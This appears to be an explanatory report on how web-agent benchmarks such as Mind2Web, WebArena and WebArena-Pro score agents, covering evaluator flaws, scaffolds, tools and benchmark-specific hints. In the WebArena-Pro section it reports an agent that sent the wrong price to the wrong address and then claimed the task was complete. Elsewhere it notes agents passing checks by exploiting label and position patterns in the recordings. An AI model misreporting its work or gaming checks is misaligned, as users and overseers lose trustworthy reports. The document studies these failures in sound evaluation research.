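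A tester also can't return a live site to an earlier state. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) compares its agent with one that tries out several actions before committing to one, but only on self-hosted sites, because the other agent's method wasn't feasible on the live ones.

### What saved pages are still good for

Saved pages avoid these problems because they are the same for everyone, they still work after the real website has changed, and an agent can't accidentally place an order on them. In their live tests, Zheng and colleagues had to exclude tasks that needed a login, and they had to watch the agent closely to prevent harm. The standard deviation of the step success rate was at most 0.8 points when Deng and colleagues ran their trained models five times on the saved pages, changing only how the elements were grouped into questions.

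Scoring each step separately also helps show what makes tasks difficult for an agent. MindAct scored more than 10 points lower on new websites than on familiar ones, but about the same on new websites as in new domains. Deng and colleagues inferred that unfamiliar page designs cause more trouble than unfamiliar subjects. ScribeAgent's results fit this explanation. It had not trained on any Mind2Web tasks, and it scored about 51% on all three test sets.

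It is hard to tell whether agents fail because they choose the wrong action or because they can't find the right element on the page. Shlomov, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) tested the two abilities separately in *From Grounding to Planning*. They first gave an agent the name of each element to use, and it found 90.4% of 777 elements. About half of the misses were due to the dataset, which had instructions as vague as "Click on 5". They then gave the agent only the overall goal for the 703 steps where it had found the element, and it chose the recorded element 49.1% of the time. They concluded that planning is the main obstacle.

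Zheng and colleagues had attributed more of the failures to finding the element, since GPT-4V scored 20 to 30 points higher when people found it instead. But the two tests were not equally hard. Shlomov and colleagues gave the agent the element's own name, and had removed elements that had no name or had an indistinguishable duplicate. In Zheng and colleagues' test, GPT-4V had to find elements from its own descriptions, on pages where such duplicates remained.

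The 49.1% also understates the agent's planning ability, because a good plan that differs from the recording is marked wrong. Shlomov and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the agent a short list of options that always included the recorded element. The agent chose that element 58% of the time from 50 options, 75% from five and 86% from two. With only two options, the other one is less likely to be a reasonable alternative, so a larger share of those errors were probably real mistakes. Planning was therefore a weakness of these 2024 models, but the experiment can't establish how large it was.

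An agent can also score higher by exploiting patterns in the recordings. The recorded elements tend to have short labels and to be near the top of the page. When Shlomov and colleagues favoured such elements in a list of 30 candidates, accuracy rose from 40.1% to 49.1%. Favouring them may also work on other websites, but it doesn't require the agent to understand the task any better.

### Saved pages in 2025 and 2026

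Researchers still use Mind2Web's saved pages to find faults in the software around a model. Röder and colleagues examined an agent that splits each page into sections, proposes an action for each section, and picks one. With GPT-4o, the right action was among the proposals for 62.9% of steps, but the agent's rule of taking the first usable proposal lowered the final score to 48.8%. A success rate alone would not have shown that the agent was discarding correct actions. Letting a language model choose among the proposals raised the score to 54.3%.

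Such tests also make it quick to compare designs. In *Synapse*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) had earlier found that giving GPT-3.5 a much shorter list of page elements improved its step success by 32% in relative terms, even though the list included the right element only 53% of the time, down from 86%. The shorter list had fewer irrelevant elements to distract the model.

The saved pages are less useful for measuring overall progress. Wizwand's *Multimodal-Mind2Web* page tracks results on a version of the dataset that includes screenshots. The best step success rate it lists for new websites is 62.2%, slightly below the 65.0% that GPT-4V reached in 2024 when people located the page elements for it. The list may lack the strongest models of late 2026. But if around half of the actions marked as errors are reasonable, even an agent that made no real mistakes would score well below 100%.

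Newer studies of planning use the live version, Mind2Web-Live. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), Aghzal, Stein and Yao had a language model turn the required states of its 104 test tasks into short written plans, which they corrected by hand. They used these as reference plans and assessed an agent's planning separately from how it carries out the plan and how it revises the plan when something goes wrong. Comparing plans ignores individual clicks, so it is much more tolerant than Mind2Web's original scoring, but an unusual plan that works can still differ from the reference.

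## How does WebArena decide that a task is done?

WebArena checks the result of an attempt, not the steps taken, so an agent doesn't have to repeat anyone's recorded clicks. WebShop also scores results, but it uses one formula for all purchases. WebArena's tasks range from looking up an old order to editing a file in a software project, so each task has its own check.

### Four websites and their users

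To choose realistic sites, Zhou and colleagues sorted about 200 samples from their own browser histories into categories. They built a working site for each of the four most common categories, using open-source software and data taken mostly from real websites.

| Site | Content | The agent's account |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | about 90,000 products | a customer with over 35 orders in two years |
| Discussion forum | 95 groups modelled on Reddit's, with 127,390 posts | an active member with many posts and comments |
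| Software development (GitLab) | 300 code repositories | a developer who maintains several popular projects |
| Store management | sample data for an online store | an owner who can read and change everything |

The agent starts each task with these accounts already open, so tasks can include personal questions, such as when the user last bought shampoo. A model can't answer such questions from general knowledge, unlike many HotPotQA questions, though it may have seen WebArena's public task files in training.

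Each site runs in a Docker container, a package that holds the site's software and database. To restore a site, the tester deletes the container and starts a new one from the original, which takes up to a minute.

But the standard instructions, which Ecosyste.ms' *webarena-benchmarks* reproduces, call for a reset only after all 812 tasks, so an agent's changes can affect its later tasks. For example, one task is to delete a scammer's reviews, and another, which Steel.dev gives as an example, is to count the store's reviews that mention the word "disappointed". An agent that deletes too many reviews in the first task could later count the remaining ones correctly and still fail, because the stored answer is based on the original reviews.

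### From 241 templates to 812 tasks

The researchers wrote the tasks themselves after exploring each site for a few minutes. Each goal had to take more than one or two actions and go beyond the obvious, for example by adding a constraint. It also had to work as a template with replaceable parts. For example, "create a {{site1}} account identical to my {{site2}} one" can produce one task to copy a GitLab account to the forum and another to copy a shop account to GitLab.

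The 241 templates yield 812 tasks, or just over three each on average. Tasks from one template can differ in difficulty. For example, copying one code repository takes much less work than copying every repository from Facebook. But they are still similar, so the 812 tasks provide less independent evidence than 812 unrelated tasks would.

WebArena has three kinds of task. In information-seeking tasks, such as the shampoo question, the agent must give an answer in text. In navigation tasks, it must reach a certain page, such as the list of merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to the user. In the third kind, it must create or change something, such as a post, an order or a privacy setting.

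### Three ways to check an answer

For each information-seeking task, two annotators worked out the reference answer separately, and a third settled any disagreement. One of three functions then compares the agent's answer with the reference.

WebArena's strictest check on a text answer is exact match. When the task is to name the customer with the most cancellations, the only accepted answer is "Samantha Jones", so a full sentence containing her name would fail.

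The second function checks whether the answer contains required phrases. One task gives a phone number and asks for the customer's name and email address, so the answer must contain both "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com". The function ignores all other text, so an agent could also pass by listing every customer's name and email address.

The third is an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether two answers mean the same thing. One task asks for a comparison of the walking and driving times between two places in Pittsburgh. The judge has to accept "2 hours 58 minutes" as well as "2h58min", and detect whether the agent has swapped the two times. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4, which could return "correct", "incorrect" or "partially correct", with only "correct" earning a point.

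GPT-4 judges the answers to 82 of the 812 tasks, and 49 of those answers are dates or durations. It made no mistakes when tested on 900 dates and 900 durations in various formats. The researchers also checked 40 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 39. That sample is too small to rule out an error rate of 10%, but even at that rate GPT-4 would misjudge only about three of the other 33 tasks, or 0.4 percentage points of the total score.

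### Programs that inspect the website

For the other two kinds of task, three of the researchers wrote small programs that examine the site. Each program finds the relevant content with a database query, a request to the site's programming interface, or a script that reads part of a page. It then checks that content for an exact match or for required phrases.

The check for the merge-request task compares the address of the agent's current page with a stored address. The agent can reach that page through the menus or by typing the address. But if it adds a sorting option that changes the address, it will fail an exact match even though the page lists the same requests.

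Another task is to post a question on the forum about whether the user needs a car in New York City. The program finds the latest post, then checks that its address contains "/f/nyc" (the New York group) and that its text contains "a car in NYC". By these rules, five possible attempts would get the following verdicts:

| What the agent does | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Posts "Do I need a car in NYC?" in the New York group | success |
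| Deletes one of the user's old posts, then posts the same question | success |
| Posts "Nobody needs a car in NYC" in the New York group | success |
| Posts "Do I need a car in New York City?" in the New York group | failure |
| Posts the right question, then an unrelated one | failure |

The errors in rows three and four come from the phrase matching, and a better program could correct them. *WebArena Verified*, an audit of all 812 tasks, replaced this kind of matching with stricter comparisons.

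The problem in the second row is harder to fix because the program doesn't inspect the content that was damaged. To catch the damage, the program would have to compare the whole site with its expected state, and someone would have to decide which other changes are acceptable.

Checking the result also doesn't show how the agent reached it. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the agent must plan a route between Pittsburgh's art museums and add it to a file in a repository. They expect it to find the museums on Wikipedia and their locations on the map. But an agent that remembers the museums from training can skip Wikipedia, and one that guesses a good order can skip the map. Both could pass, because the program checks only the repository. This is fair if the score measures whether the user got what they asked for, but a pass is weak evidence that the agent can gather information from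 several sites.

### Tasks that nobody can complete

Some WebArena tasks are impossible because the site lacks the information or function, or because the user doesn't have permission. One is to find the shop's contact number, which isn't on the site. The right response is "N/A". WebArena includes these tasks to test whether agents make things up.

Their results reveal how many such tasks there are. Without any instruction about impossible tasks, GPT-4 succeeded on 13.02% of the possible tasks, 44.44% of the impossible ones and 14.41% overall. If $p$ is the share of impossible tasks, then

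$$14.41 = 13.02(1-p) + 44.44p$$

$$p = \frac{14.41 - 13.02}{44.44 - 13.02} \approx 0.044$$

In WebArena, 36 of the 812 tasks are impossible, and the correct answer to them is "N/A". An agent that answered "N/A" every time without opening a page would therefore score about 4.4%. Google's text-bison-001 scored slightly higher in 2023, at 5.05%, and completed 31 of the possible tasks.

The researchers also tested the prompt with an added sentence telling the agent to answer "N/A" if it believed a task was impossible. The counts in this table are calculated from their percentages.

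| Model | Extra sentence | Possible tasks completed (of 776) | Impossible tasks recognised (of 36) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | no | 101 | 16 | 14.41 |
| GPT-4 | yes | 67 | 28 | 11.70 |
| GPT-3.5 | no | 47 | 3 | 6.16 |
| GPT-3.5 | yes | 50 | 21 | 8.75 |

With the extra sentence, GPT-4 recognised 12 more impossible tasks but completed 34 fewer possible ones. It gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks, so its 28 correct "N/A" answers don't show much judgment. An agent that gave up at random that often would get about 20 of the 36 impossible tasks right.

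The same sentence improved GPT-3.5's score, almost entirely through the impossible tasks. Whether it helps also depends on how many tasks are impossible. Judging by GPT-4's success rates on possible and impossible tasks, it would have scored higher with the sentence than without it if more than about 12% of the tasks had been impossible. The 14.41% that people usually quote for GPT-4 therefore comes from a prompt that suits a test with few impossible tasks.

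### Five students and 78.24%

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues asked five computer science graduate students to attempt 170 of the tasks, with much the same guidelines as the agents. The students completed 78.24% of them. There were fewer tasks than templates because similar templates shared a single task, according to the project's code page, WebArena (2023). The page counts 179 recorded tasks, but 133 successes out of 170 gives 78.24%, and no whole number of successes out of 179 gives that rate.

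The students took an average of 110 seconds per task. They got 74.68% of the information-seeking tasks right and 81.32% of the others, and they recognised all the impossible tasks in their sample.

In about half of their 37 failures, the students misread the task or left it incomplete. For example, one student gave a travel distance when the task asked for a travel time, and others gave a name without the email address or filled in only part of a product form. Without these mistakes, they would have scored about 89%.

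More careful people could therefore score above the human figure, as could professionals who use these tools every day. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't know what a merge request is would probably do worse. The figure also has a standard error of about three percentage points, because it is based on only 170 tasks.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

In May 2026, researchers at the Japanese company NEC reported that their agent had exceeded the human success rate. In *cotomi Act*, Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues (2026) report a success rate of 80.4% on the tasks from the human test, by their count 179. They also calculated the success rates of some earlier agents on those tasks.

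| Reported | Agent | All 812 tasks (%) | Human-test tasks (%) | Hints about particular sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 14.41 | – | no |
| 2024 | SteP | 33.5 | 40.8 | yes |
| January 2025 | OpenAI Operator | 58.1 | – | yes |
| February 2025 | IBM CUGA | 61.7 | 64.3 | yes |
| by May 2026 | OpAgent | 71.6 | 74.9 | yes |
| May 2026 | cotomi Act | 75.7 | 80.4 | no |

*From Oyamada and colleagues, except for GPT-4's result, which is from Zhou and colleagues.*

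Every agent with both scores did three to seven points better on the tasks given to the students than on the full benchmark. Those tasks were easier, so comparing the students' 78.24% with an agent's score on all 812 tasks overstates the human lead.

On the same tasks, cotomi Act's lead over the students is about two points, or four tasks, which is well within the margin of error. Oyamada and colleagues also had three people check every automatic verdict and correct the mistakes. The same check might have changed the students' score. The result is good evidence that an agent had matched the students by early 2026, but not that it had outperformed them.

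Other differences in setup make it hard to read the table as a steady rise in ability. The hints in the last column are about navigating WebArena's own sites, so they wouldn't help an agent elsewhere. Success rates also depend on the model. *WebNavigator* (2026) reports rates between 47.8% and 63.3% for the same scaffold with four different models.

Even the number of tasks behind a score can be unclear. Steel.dev lists an agent called WebTactix at 74.3%, with 594 of 812 tasks correct. But 594 out of 812 is 73.2%, and a score of 74.3% would require a total of 799 tasks.

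In 2026, AI developers also reported results on WebArena-Verified, the audited version of the benchmark, which keeps the original sites. In March, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* gave that model a score of 67.3%, up from 65.4% for GPT-5.2. The highest scores in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from November, are a few points higher:

| Model | WebArena-Verified (%) |
|---|---|
| NorthCUA-Pro | 73.9 |
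| GPT-6 Astra | 71.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 71.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 71.3 |
| NorthCUA-Mini | 70.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.3 |

The report is by the developers of NorthCUA-Pro and the smaller NorthCUA-Mini, two models trained to operate computers. They tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 themselves and took the scores of Kimi-K3 and Claude Fable 5 from published results. Because the checks have changed since 2023, these scores can't be compared with the earlier series or with the students' 78.24%.

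The step limit has also changed. Zhou and colleagues stopped an agent after 30 steps, a limit that *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) also uses. NorthCUA-Pro made at least 50 decisions in 24 of its successful attempts, and 93 in one of them. Without those 24 successes, its score would be three points lower.

NorthCUA-Pro completed 76.3% of the tasks that involve one site but 35.4% of those that involve several. Only 48 tasks involve several sites, so most of its failures were on single-site tasks. If it had done as well on the multi-site tasks as on the rest, its total would have risen by just 2.4 points.

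### WebArena-Pro

*WebArena-Pro* keeps the self-hosted sites but changes how the tests run and how the evaluator scores them. It has 300 tasks on 20 applications, including team chat, email, accounting, design and flight booking. Nine of the applications are adapted from open-source software, and the other 11 were built with help from AI. Every task has its own template, and each application returns to its starting state before every task, so a mistake in one task can't affect later ones. In 79 of the tasks, the agent needs information from audio or video.

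The evaluator works through a short list of criteria that people wrote for each task, and an attempt succeeds only if it meets all of them. In one task, a team's chat history contains news about a client meeting, and the agent has to record it in a new file. The criteria are:

1. The agent viewed the chat history.
2. The agent typed "Client Meeting Update" as the name of a new file.
3. The file states that the meeting has moved to next Thursday.
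4. The file exists in the right application.

The first two criteria check the agent's actions, and the last two check the result, as in the original WebArena. The first would catch an agent that guessed the date. Checking actions also brings back some of Mind2Web's problem, because an agent that creates the file in an unexpected way might not meet the second criterion.

To reduce this risk, the evaluator can try up to three methods for each criterion. A program first checks the site's data or the agent's answer. If that fails, another program looks for patterns in the agent's actions and the addresses it visited. If that also fails, an LLM judge reads the record of the attempt and decides. When only one result is correct, such as an exact name, the evaluator uses the first program's decision as the final one.

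The later methods can only change a failure to a success, so they fix some cases where the first program rejected a good attempt, but none where it accepted a bad one. In a test on 300 attempts, the judge agreed with people on 89.5% of the criteria.

The ICML 2026 abstract of *WebArena-Pro* reports a best score of 37.0%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By November, Codex and Claude Code shared the best score, 62.3%. Better models are only part of the reason for the rise, because the scaffold also affects the score. In the November results, Gemini 3.1 Pro completes 29.3% of the tasks with the plain GenericAgent scaffold and 48.0% with OpenCode, a scaffold made for programming.

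The WebArena-Pro score also depends on how the designers chose the tasks. They ran an agent on each candidate task and discarded it if the agent solved it on the first attempt. Like HotPotQA, WebArena-Pro is therefore hard partly because its designers removed the easy examples. On a separate set of 100 easier tasks for developers, Gemini 3.1 Pro with GenericAgent scored 77.0%.

Tasks that involve several applications are harder, as on WebArena-Verified. Codex completed 67.2% of the single-application tasks and 52.1% of the multi-application tasks, while Claude Code completed 65.7% and 55.2%.

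An agent's report that it has finished a task is unreliable. In one task, an agent using the model Qwen 3.6 27B had to look up the price of a music subscription in a finance application and email it to a colleague called Bob. The agent sent the wrong price to the wrong address and reported that the task was complete.

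## How do the permitted actions and the software around the model change the score?

The same model can get very different scores on the same tasks, depending on the actions a benchmark permits and on the scaffold, the software around the model. A person ordering a white Xbox with at least 512 GB of storage has to word a search, recognise a suitable listing, and find the buttons that lead to the checkout. The permitted actions and the scaffold can each make some of these steps easier or remove them.

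### One order, six sets of actions

The last row of this table involves an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that a website offers to other programs.

| Allowed action | How it would help to order the console | What it makes easier | What stays difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and look up by name (HotPotQA, FEVER) | The agent can read about the Xbox but can't buy it | There is no page layout to deal with | Knowing the name of the right article |
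| Choose a listed button (WebShop) | After typing a query, the agent picks from the buttons offered | Finding the button | Wording the query, judging the products |
| Click a numbered element (WebArena) | `click [1582]` presses "Add to Cart" | Pointing at the button | Picking the right element, planning the route |
| Click screen coordinates | `mouse_click(x=121, y=197)` presses whatever is there | Using anything visible, even if the page's code doesn't label it | Locating the button in an image, planning the route |
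| Go to an address | The agent opens the search results or the basket directly | Planning a route through menus | Knowing how the site forms its addresses |
| Call an API | The agent sends the shop a search request, then an order | Finding elements, planning the route | Picking the right command and filling in its details |

*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) compared four ways for an agent to shop at the same simulated electronics shops. One agent clicked through the shops' pages. Another searched a prebuilt index of those pages and placed orders by calling functions. The third used a different API for each shop, and the fourth used an API that accepts questions in everyday language and has the same format at every shop.

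| Task | Clicking | Search index | Separate APIs | Common API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fully specified product | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Find a product for a vague request | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Find the cheapest suitable offer | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Fill the basket or check out | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

*F1 averaged over four models, from Steiner and colleagues.*

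Avoiding the web pages helped most when the request was precise or the agent only had to carry out a purchase. It made little difference when the request was vague, presumably because the agent still had to judge which products were suitable. The comparison also favours the other agents over the clicking agent, because they had a search engine that matches by meaning while the clicking agent had to use the shops' own search boxes. Clicking isn't always an obstacle, since GPT-4.1 completed all 15 basket and checkout tasks that way, although GPT-5 completed only two-thirds.

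### Clicking as multiple choice

When every element has a number, an agent can click by choosing from a list, and the software finds the element on the screen. Zhou and colleagues describe this as an "n-way classification problem", where $n$ is the number of elements. An agent that clicks by coordinates has to pick a point inside the element, and a screen of 1280 by 720 pixels has 921,600 points.

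Choosing the right page element gets easier as the list of candidates gets shorter. A random guess would be right about once in 1,135 tries on an average Mind2Web page, and once in 50 on the shortlist that MindAct uses. MindAct then gives its larger model five candidates at a time, as Shen and colleagues describe, while Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4V groups of 17. Two agents may therefore be given quite different choices even when the saved pages are identical.

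Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4V identify elements by describing them or by choosing from labels drawn on the screenshot. *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent* (2024) reports that choosing from a written list worked better than either method, but not as well as having people find the element.

To make such differences easier to control, De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues (2024), in *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*, put several benchmarks behind a common interface, so an agent written for one can run on the others without new code. They included WebArena, one of the five benchmarks in this report's title, but WebShop and the live version of Mind2Web were still candidates for inclusion.

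BrowserGym lets researchers choose which actions to allow. In one example, an agent can press a forum's "Upvote" button by using its number, its coordinates, or Python code. Code is the most flexible option, but it often requires the agent to know how the page is built. BrowserGym also reports failed actions to the agent. If a menu covers the button it tried to click, the next observation includes an error message, so the agent can close the menu and try again. Without that message, an agent might repeat the same click.

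Allowing fewer actions can raise the score. In *AgentOccam* (2024), removing actions that the researchers considered non-essential improved results on every WebArena site they tested. They suggest the extra options had distracted the model.

### Text, HTML and screenshots

A page's HTML can exceed a million tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), and even its accessibility tree can exceed 100,000, so scaffolds often shorten the page. One BrowserGym option cuts off the bottom. If that removes the "Add to Cart" button, no model can choose it from the list.

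Text also leaves out most of what a page looks like. An agent may need a screenshot to see that a console is white, or that a pop-up is covering a button. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of screenshots on two WebArena sites, using GPT-5 and three scaffolds. WebArena's tasks don't require images, but with ordinary browsing, screenshots raised the success rate by 3.8 to 9.7 percentage points.

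Screenshots don't help every agent. Steiner and colleagues turned them off for their clicking agent because adding them to the accessibility tree had lowered its scores in earlier tests on the same shops.

The kind of information a task requires can also change which model scores higher. De Chezelles and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o with the same scaffold, GenericAgent. Claude led 36.2% to 31.4% on WebArena, where both models read only text. On VisualWebArena, a related benchmark whose tasks depend on images, GPT-4o led 26.7% to 21.0%.

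### Browsing against programming interfaces

One WebArena task asks how many commits (saved changes) a user called SaptakS made to a software project. An agent that browsed the site ran out of its 15 steps while scrolling through other people's commits. Another agent requested the full list from GitLab's API and counted the matching ones with three lines of code.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Browsing*, used this example to introduce a test of GPT-4o on all 812 tasks.

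| Site | API commands | Browsing only (%) | API only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 988 | 12.8 | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Map | 53 | 20.2 | 45.4 | 45.9 |
| Shop | 556 | 10.2 | 25.1 | 25.7 |
| Store management | 556 | 22.0 | 20.3 | 41.2 |
| Forum | 31 | 10.4 | 18.9 | 51.9 |
| Tasks on several sites | – | 10.4 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| All tasks | – | 14.8 | 29.2 | 38.9 |

APIs helped most on GitLab and the map, where they covered most of what the tasks required. The store's API had no command for deleting reviews, so an agent limited to APIs couldn't remove a product's negative reviews. The agent that could also browse found the product through the API and deleted the reviews in the browser. Song and colleagues judged half of a sample of 100 tasks impossible with APIs alone.

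The forum result depends partly on software that the researchers wrote. The forum originally had 18 API commands, and none for voting on posts. They added 13, modelled on Reddit, and the API-only agent's success rate rose from 9.4% to 18.9%. They wrote the new commands without looking at the WebArena tasks, but the agent was still using a different forum from the one in the original benchmark.

The table probably exaggerates the advantage of APIs, because the browsing agent was weak. De Chezelles and colleagues got 31.4% from GPT-4o with browsing alone, more than double the 14.8% here and slightly above the API-only result. They may have used a different version of GPT-4o, but they also cite 23.5% for an older version with a similar scaffold. Song and colleagues' agents differed in more than their allowed actions. The agent that combined both methods could also run code, unlike the browsing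 agent. That may help explain why it completed 51.9% of the forum tasks, while the other two together could have completed at most 29.3%.

### When do added tools help?

Lou and colleagues tested five models on WebArena's single-site tasks with three scaffolds, each with its tools turned off and then on. A tool is a single command that can replace a series of clicks. People wrote the APIs that serve as tools in Hybrid-Agent, the combined agent from Song and colleagues. Language models wrote the tools for the other two scaffolds, GPT-4o for SkillWeaver and, as far as the researchers could tell, GPT-5-mini for WALT.

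| Model | WALT, off | WALT, on | SkillWeaver, off | SkillWeaver, on | Hybrid-Agent, off | Hybrid-Agent, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.9 | 50.9 | 39.2 | 37.4 | 36.5 | 49.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.2 | 46.0 | 26.0 | 27.3 | 19.3 | 38.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 44.5 | 46.6 | 32.8 | 30.4 | 26.2 | 42.7 |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 23.6 | 22.9 | 16.6 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.4 | 28.6 | 11.0 | 13.1 | 10.1 | 22.5 |

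*Success rate (%) with tools off and on, averaged over five sites, from Lou and colleagues.*

The human-written APIs helped every model, by 12 to 20 points. Tools written by a language model reliably helped only models clearly weaker than the one that wrote them. To check this, the researchers had different models write WALT's tools for the forum. GPT-5 completed 47.4% of the tasks without tools, 37.7% with tools written by GPT-4o, and 48.2% with its own. A weak model's score with a strong model's tools therefore partly reflects the strong model's ability.

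Many of SkillWeaver's tools were too specialised to be useful, such as one long routine for a particular task, and a large share were never used in the test. GPT-5 did better when the tools were rewritten as plain-language instructions than it did with the original tools or with browsing alone. It could adapt or ignore an instruction, whereas a tool runs the same way every time. GPT-5-nano didn't benefit in the same way.

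The choice of scaffold mattered more than any of this for GPT-5. With all tools off, it scored 52.9% in WALT and 36.5% in Hybrid-Agent. GPT-5-mini in WALT beat GPT-5 in either of the other scaffolds. The runs covered slightly different numbers of tasks, but that can explain only a few points of the gap. A better explanation is that the scaffolds give the model different input. WALT provides a simplified page and a screenshot, while Hybrid-Agent joins the HTML and the accessibility tree into one long text, truncates it, and leaves out the screenshot.

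### Dividing the credit between model and scaffold

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for two scaffolds, SeeAct and Browser-Use, on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites. Neither scaffold is simply better than the other, so researchers can't compare the models by subtracting a scaffold's advantage.

| Model | SeeAct (%) | Browser-Use (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
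| o3 | 39.0 | 29.0 | 34.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 38.4 |
| Average | 37.9 | 34.5 | 36.2 |

*The averages are calculations.*

With SeeAct, o3 is slightly ahead. With Browser-Use, Claude is ahead by 11 points. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, offer a way to measure this kind of mismatch. For a model $m$ and a scaffold $h$ (they call it a harness), the interaction residual is

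$$\Delta_{m,h} = v_{m,h} - \bar{v}_{m} - \bar{v}_{h} + \bar{v}$$

where $v_{m,h}$ is the result for the pair, $\bar{v}_m$ the model's average, $\bar{v}_h$ the scaffold's average, and $\bar{v}$ the average of everything. They apply it to the share of attempts that end properly, but it works for success rates too. For o3 with SeeAct, it gives

$$39.0 - 34.0 - 37.9 + 36.2 = 3.3$$

This pair scored 3.3 points higher than the two averages would predict. In this small table, each model's average is 2.2 points from the overall average and each scaffold's is 1.7 points from it, so the pairing matters more than either the model or the scaffold alone. With 300 tasks, the 3.3-point difference has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The exact numbers would change if the table included other models or scaffolds, so no fixed share of o3's 39.0% can be attributed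 to the model.

Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of the same kind, with four models, four scaffolds and six benchmarks. MiniMax M3 solved 62.8% of a set of long programming tasks with the OpenCode scaffold and 30.6% with Codex CLI. But on a long-context planning benchmark, it scored 21.0% with OpenCode and 87.0% with Codex CLI. None of the six benchmarks tests web browsing, so the effects may differ in size for web-browsing agents.

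They also sort attempts by whether they crash or run out of time, stop normally without leaving a result the evaluator can use, or finish properly. Crashes and timeouts are a reason to examine how the scaffold handles errors. If the agent finishes properly but gets the task wrong, the researchers suggest looking at its planning and whether it carried out its plan.

Not every failure of that last kind comes from the model. On a benchmark of multi-day office work, Kimi K2.7 finished properly in every attempt with Codex CLI but scored an average of 12 out of 100. With OpenCode, it finished properly in 88% of attempts and scored 70. In 40.5% of attempts with another scaffold, Pi CLI, the model's output at least once announced an action that never followed. Those attempts scored almost as well as the other Pi CLI attempts, so the missing actions don't explain Pi CLI's low average of 12.

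The most direct evidence that the software around the model affects a web agent's score comes from studying the steps between the model's proposal and the final click. When Röder and colleagues changed how their Mind2Web agent chose among the model's proposed actions, its score rose, so that software had caused some of the agent's errors.

### Instructions written for the test sites

A scaffold can also contain directions for the websites used in the test. *SteP* (2023) divides web tasks among written routines, each with instructions for one kind of subtask. It raised the success rate on WebArena from 15% to 33%, and on its forum tasks from 11% to 59%. According to *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), experts wrote 14 of these routines specifically for WebArena.

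*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) uses SteP to show how a high score can mislead. Several forum tasks involve opening a user's profile, which SteP is instructed to do by adding "/user/" and the person's name to the site's address. This works on WebArena's forum, but it would fail if the forum changed its address format, or on a site that uses a different one. The paper accepts that such routines make sense for an agent with a fixed set of known tasks, but objects that people might read the leaderboard as a guide to how well agents handle the web in general.

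The study recommends testing agents on whatever they should handle without preparation. An agent for one shop should face changes to that shop, and a general web agent should face tasks it hasn't seen. Of eight benchmarks that covered a whole domain such as web browsing, seven, including WebArena, had neither set aside unseen tasks nor planned to.

Later agents, such as OpenAI Operator, also had hints about WebArena's sites. cotomi Act had no hints and still outscored these agents, so hints are no longer necessary for a high score. However, they still make it harder to compare agents that had them with agents that didn't.

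Agents can now do much of the tuning themselves. SkillWeaver explores a site before the test, practices on tasks it sets itself, and turns successful attempts into tools. Nobody has to write directions for the test tasks, but the agent still learns about the test sites in advance. *Agent Workflow Memory* learns routines from earlier tasks as it works through WebArena, because the benchmark has no separate training tasks. On later tasks, it can therefore use experience that an agent without this memory would not have.

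*SCAFFOLD* (2026), a method for learning reusable skills, uses a stricter test. It divides Online-Mind2Web's websites by subject, so that the agent learns on nine subjects and is tested on the other three (jobs, travel and government services). Every agent in the comparison had the same base model, tasks and number of self-improvement rounds. A gain under these conditions is much better evidence of a general skill than a gain on sites the agent has already explored.

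### Scoring the system that people use

Developers can reasonably reply that customers use a complete product, not a model on its own, so the product's score is the one that matters. A plain scaffold isn't neutral either, and may understate what a model can do. The best of the six models that De Chezelles and colleagues tested with GenericAgent scored 6.9% on AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web searches. The top score on the benchmark's leaderboard at the time was 27%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did much better on WebArena-Pro with OpenCode than with GenericAgent.

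This is a good argument for testing complete systems. It can even justify site-specific instructions because, as De Chezelles and colleagues point out, a company may want an agent only for its internal website. But the argument applies only if the customer gets the tested system and uses it on similar sites. Instructions for WebArena's forum don't help someone who wants an agent to order an Xbox. A developer choosing a model for an existing scaffold also learns little from the model's score in a different one.

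A report on a complete system should therefore state:

- the versions of the model and scaffold, and the date of the test
- the allowed actions, the form in which the agent saw each page, and the step limit
- any added tools or site-specific instructions, who or what wrote them, and whether the author had seen the test tasks or sites
- the number of retries (GenericAgent gives a model four attempts to produce a readable action)
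- any tasks left out, such as the eight that SteP's developers removed from WebArena

A claim about the model itself also requires results for other models in the same scaffold, preferably in more than one scaffold, and with any added tools turned off.

Published work often omits some of these details. Lou and colleagues couldn't tell from WALT's paper or code which model had written its tools, so they assumed it was the one in the default settings. They also had to fix problems with logins and hard-coded web addresses before they could reproduce its results. BrowserGym automates part of the record-keeping by saving the software versions, operating system and time of each run. It can also repeat an earlier run's actions and show where the model's input has changed.

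## How often is the verdict of success or failure wrong?

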